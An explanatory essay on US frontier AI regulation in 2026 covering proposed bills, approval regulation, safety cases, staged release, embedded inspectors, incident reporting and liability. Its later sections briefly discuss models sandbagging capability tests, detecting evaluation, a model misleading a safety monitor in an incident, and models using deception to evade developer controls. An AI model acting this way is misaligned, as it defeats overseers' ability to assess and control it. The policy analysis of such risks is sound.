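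The government soon showed that it could stop a release anyway. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes what happened. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". In August the administration finished its framework for voluntary reviews and reportedly chose not to publish it.

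The think tank, which is critical of the administration, calls this licensing in all but name. The export controls applied to one company's models, and OpenAI agreed to the delay, though it had good reason to after just watching a competitor lose its product. Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation also requires mandatory tests whose results determine the decision. Because the framework is secret, nobody outside the process can tell whether the reviews work that way.

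In August a group of senators objected to the uncertainty. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the office of Sen. Gillibrand, argued that proper review of frontier models "requires a statutory framework" with rules that companies and their customers can understand. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for verifiable evidence to replace faith in institutions.

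On September 29 Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until the end of December to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and carries no penalties.

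### Three bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in June that would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state laws.

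By December there were three main proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. The comparison below follows *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), with some details of FRONTIER taken from its July version.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Rep. Lori Trahan (revised version) |
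| What it reviews | Advanced models | Frontier models, and potentially how fast their abilities grow | Mainly the developer's safety framework |
| When | Before release | Before release or use inside the company | Through regular audits, with a report on each new model by the time of its release |
| Who checks | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations |
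| Can the government refuse release? | Yes, every release needs approval | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | It can block a dangerous model, but release needs no prior approval |

All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. SAFE AI would require models to meet safety standards set by the government, whereas FRONTIER has no binding federal standards.

A review backlog would delay releases under MONITOR, because models would have to wait for approval, but under FRONTIER it would more likely mean that a dangerous model went on sale before anyone stopped it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar problem in a proposal for mandatory tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. CAISI could not have blocked a release, and developers could have gone ahead if it missed its deadline.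 If six companies each released a major model every two months, and a team of evaluators needed 30 days for each, one team could finish about 12 of the 36 reviews a year, and the other 24 models would go out unreviewed.

None of the three proposals is law. Schiff introduced MONITOR on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. SAFE AI is still a discussion draft, although its sponsors include a Republican, Maloy. Obernolte is not a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, and the July version was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to be introduced again. Most of SAFE AI would also take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim calls "a very, very long wait". If Congress passed it in June 2027, developers would not face most of its requirements until December 2028.

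### How frontier models differ from drugs

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval regulation fits current frontier models. One obstacle is that a regulator can't easily define what it is reviewing. Nobody has a clear measure of how dangerous a general-purpose model is, so laws tend to use the amount of computing used to train it. *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the threshold in the July FRONTIER bill as 10²⁶ operations. The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, also counts later fine-tuning and modification. The law would therefore cover a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tuned with another 3 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

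That rule would not cover changes that take little effort but have large effects, such as the new scaffold that raised Claude Opus 4.5's programming score by nearly ten points. A regulator that asked for a new review after every such change would have more reviews than it could handle, since thousands of customers write their own scaffolds. If it ignored these changes, it would be approving a model whose abilities it had only partly measured.

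Variation among agents makes it harder for a regulator to pool experience with them, as the FDA does with a drug. If one company's customer-service agent leaks data, the regulator can't assume that another agent built on the same model will too, because the two may have different tools and safeguards. The companies that build these agents often lack the expertise and model access needed to test them thoroughly.

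The harms are harder to measure too. Carpenter and Ezell cite the economist Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. The July FRONTIER text covers, among other things, a model that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such an event would be easy to recognise, but regulators have almost no record to use in estimating its likelihood. If 20 models had each been in use for three years without one, the zero-failure bound would still allow a chance of up to 5% per model per year. That calculation also assumes that different models can be treated as repeated trials of the same product.

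There may be harms that nobody has identified, but Carpenter and Ezell warn regulators against choosing the strictest rule based only on the worst outcome they can imagine. People can imagine almost any technology leading to disaster, so a regulator also has to consider how likely that disaster is and how people would respond.

Approval before sale also comes too late for risks that arise during development. A failed drug usually goes unused, but a thief could copy an unreleased model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a developer should need approval for a large training run or for the data centre that stores the result. The hacking incidents during tests in 2026 make that question more pressing. SAFE AI would require evaluation before a company used a model internally, but some of the tests in which those incidents occurred might come even earlier.

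A regulator needs to know who is developing which models. Companies that supply computing power can see large training runs, which helps a regulator identify them. But better training methods could let smaller developers reach the same abilities with less computing power, and developers abroad may face weaker rules or none.

### A century of drug regulation

Carpenter and Ezell don't regard these obstacles as permanent. American drug regulation began without a general approval requirement. A 1902 law set up something like one for vaccines, but under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 the government could act against most medicines only after they were on the market. Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. These rules depended on advances in pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials, and on crises that persuaded Congress to act. Drug regulation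 took "the better part of a century" to evolve, and device regulation about half as long.

On this view, a government can begin with registration and reporting, learn which tests predict harm, and add an approval requirement later. Countries can also learn from each other without competing to have the weakest rules. For example, European drug regulators were once more lenient than the FDA but moved towards its standards.

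The argument shows that institutions can create some of the conditions they need. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because waiting for a crisis is dangerous if it may be hard to recover from. The 56 years between 1906 and 1962 would also span many generations of AI models. Lighter rules would therefore have to produce knowledge much faster than drug regulation did, for example by requiring developers to share test results in a common format.

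### The case for approval

An approval requirement forces developers to produce evidence that they otherwise might not. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a regulator usually demands more proof than a developer would want when deciding for itself whether to launch.

Requiring approval before release also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a model stays off the market while the evidence about its safety is unclear. If the government instead had to prove that the model was dangerous, the developer could sell it during the dispute. Stein and Dunlop want the burden on the developer, which knows far more about its model than a regulator does. Representative Maloy expressed the same idea in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, saying that companies should "show they've done their homework" before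 their most powerful systems go into wide use.

The summer's incidents strengthened the political case. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for mandatory independent evaluation and government-written standards. They argued that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow. The accord's lack of penalties supports this argument, although mandatory audits and standards don't have to require approval.

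### The case against it

The most serious objection is that good enough tests don't exist. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, gives this as the reason to license private verifiers instead of just paying CAISI to test models. Approval based on weak tests could also give false assurance. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches half of those and passes every safe one. It would approve 95 models, including 5 dangerous ones, which halves the harm if nothing else changes. But if customers had been taking precautions that prevented two-thirds of the harm, and stopped because the government had approved the models, the harm would rise from the equivalent of about 3.3 dangerous models used without precautions to the equivalent of 5.

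That is as much a reason for honest labels as a reason against approval. The FDA says openly that approved drugs can injure people, and an AI regulator could likewise publish what its tests did not cover.

Delaying a release also has drawbacks. Twelve days passed between the limited preview of GPT-5.6 and the reported go-ahead for a broad launch, and a formal process could take much longer. A model that is good at finding security flaws can help defenders repair them, so holding it back may leave systems exposed. An unpredictable wait could also be worse for a company than a long one it can plan for. The senators who wrote in August favoured a legal framework partly because clear standards would preserve the incentive to build and use American models.

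Large companies can bear these costs more easily. A $20 million review adds 2% to the budget of a $1 billion model but doubles the budget of a $20 million one. Carpenter and Ezell note that small developers may be unable to comply as rigorously, and that approval may work best in an industry with few firms. A regulator's job could therefore become easier if its rules drove competitors out. The June draft left out companies with annual revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

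The Center for American Progress also warns of political abuse. An administration that chooses the "trusted partners" in secret could give its own party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the opposition. It could also hold back a critic's product. The think tank would still let the government restrict a model temporarily, but with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. These safeguards would address abuse but would not improve the tests.

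Some critics would rely on self-regulation, duties of care and lawsuits instead of approval. Carpenter and Ezell, who cite Adam Thierer among libertarian writers with this view, reply that these measures can exist alongside approval, as they do for medicines. A regulator might also use them where approval can't work.

### Putting duties on the developer

In its Precertification pilot, the FDA tried to judge companies instead of products, but it lacked the legal authority to put this approach into effect. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted rules for frontier developers on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in the states and abroad, on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

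A framework might state that the developer will test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If the model exceeds a set threshold, the company must add safeguards or withhold it. The same commitment covers the next version, so the law can work even if the model in use has changed since it was reviewed. This approach still depends on the company's procedures being effective, which requires separate evidence.

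An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests and respected the threshold, but that doesn't show that the threshold was sensible, because a company can set one that is easy to meet. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the act separates these two questions. An auditor certifies that a large developer follows its framework, while a licensed verification organisation judges whether a very large developer's framework is adequate. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes annual compliance audits with a redacted public report.

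Illinois already requires independent audits. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the June federal draft would have required large developers to have them twice a year and protected the verifiers who conduct them from liability. That protection could make verifiers more willing to criticise a model, but it also gives them less reason to be careful. A better check would compare verifiers' past judgements with later incidents. If a verifier had approved ten developers' frameworks and three of those developers then had serious failures, a regulator should find out why before renewing the verifier's licence.

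### Arguing that a model is safe

A regulator could ask for a safety case, a structured argument like the one the UN rules require for driverless cars. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described in 2024 how developers might write one for an advanced model. They distinguished four arguments: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it could cause harm but behaves reliably, or credible AI advisers judge it safe.

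The argument from inability is the easiest to check. A developer that claims its model can't carry out a cyberattack on a power grid could give experts the model, good tools and plenty of time, and show that they fail at several steps any such attack would need. Testing for the ability that makes a harm possible relaxes the premise that the harm must be common enough to appear in ordinary trials. It also requires new evidence that the experts got the best out of the model. The argument would fail if the model deliberately underperformed, or if a better scaffold appeared a month later.

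Once a model is able to carry out a harmful plan, the developer has to rely on controls or on the model's good behaviour. If a plan needs three separate actions and a monitor catches 95% of such actions, all three will get past it about once in 8,000 attempts, provided the misses are independent. But a single error could let all three through. In the Mythos 5 incident, one of Anthropic's monitors missed nearly everything because it accepted the model's mistaken explanation. The developer would therefore have to test the monitor against models that are actively trying to fool it.

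The claim that a capable model is trustworthy is even harder to support, because the model may detect that it is being tested. Using other AI systems as advisers requires someone to establish that those systems are reliable. An assessor may find either kind of argument convincing and still have little basis for estimating the probability that it is correct.

### Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI's limited preview resembled the early stages of California's driverless permits. A developer could begin with a few trusted organisations, then admit paying customers, and later give the model wider permissions. This approach relies less on the assumption that laboratory tests represent real use, because each stage adds evidence from actual users before the next begins.

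The evidence can build up quickly. Suppose a model deletes a user's files by mistake in one in a million sessions. A preview with 10,000 users who each start 20 sessions a day would produce 3 million sessions in 15 days, enough for a 95% chance of at least one such deletion. Somebody would still have to notice the deletion and connect it to the model. The developer and the regulator should therefore agree beforehand on what to log, which failures would stop the expansion and how many sessions each stage needs.

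Staging works less well for deliberate misuse. Trusted partners are unlikely to try to build a weapon, so a preview without incidents is weak evidence of what criminals will do once the model is public. The developer could hire people to attack the model during the preview, but would then be relying on tests again. The last stage may also be irreversible. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Cruise withdrew its cars, but it can't recall copies of published parameters. A regulator could reasonably demand stronger evidence before a developer publishes them.

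### Inspectors inside the company

An outside evaluator working inside a company can see risks before there is a product to approve. SAFE AI would place government staff inside developers. Schiff backed independent monitors in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), and MONITOR would use independent verification organisations. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) compares embedding evaluators with the Pentagon's practice of stationing inspectors in weapons factories. The framework would give evaluators a common scale of hazards, like the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

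An inspector can follow the model as it changes, so the review depends less on the assumption that a single tested version represents the product. She could also ask to see failed tests, which a developer might leave out of an application. The regulator would need new evidence on whether inspectors had full access, how often the company refused their requests, and whether they found problems that staff had missed. It could measure the last by planting known faults in a test environment. If the inspectors found only 6 of 20, a clean report from them would deserve little weight.

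The auditors that the six companies are due to hire will depend on those companies for their fees, so they may hesitate to report bad findings. Government evaluators avoid that conflict but are harder to recruit in sufficient numbers. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Frontier AI has far fewer companies to examine, but Boeing's experience shows the risk of having a small office rely on a much larger group of people inside the company it regulates.

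### Reporting incidents

Daniel Ho of Stanford University has pointed to the limits of testing before deployment and the need for adverse event reports, according to Biometric Update. Such reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, so oversight depends less on reviewers knowing the harms beforehand. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's law gives them 72 hours.

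Deciding what to report is the difficult part. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws' definition generally requires actual harm, such as a death, but also covers a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls. The June federal draft did not require actual harm but left out deception. A model that broke into another company's systems without injuring anyone might fall outside a definition based on harm. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials were still arguing over which ones companies must report.

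Developers would also have to report usage, because ten incidents in a million sessions would be alarming, but ten in a billion might not be. They can report only the incidents they find, and Anthropic missed one of its own for months. A regulator could check how well developers detect incidents by comparing their reports with those from customers and security researchers. If outsiders had reported 50 incidents and the developer had recorded only 20 of them, it was probably missing most of its incidents.

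### Making developers pay

Liability relaxes all three premises because a court looks at what happened and doesn't need a prediction. A developer can still be sued if the model has changed, the customer used it in an unusual setting and nobody foresaw the harm, although courts may treat any of these facts as a defence. SAFE AI would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If that liability applies without proof of carelessness, an organisation that a model hacked would not have to show which safety test the developer should have run.

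The victim would still have to show that the model caused the damage. That could require detailed logs of what the agent did, which model version it used and which permissions the customer had granted. Without those logs, the developer and the customer could each blame the other.

Liability deters developers least when the possible harm is greatest, because a developer can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, an expected harm of $100 million. A developer with $2 billion in assets would have an expected loss of only $2 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $10 million on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $100 million in expected harm. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but insurers would need to estimate the same unknown probability to set a premium.
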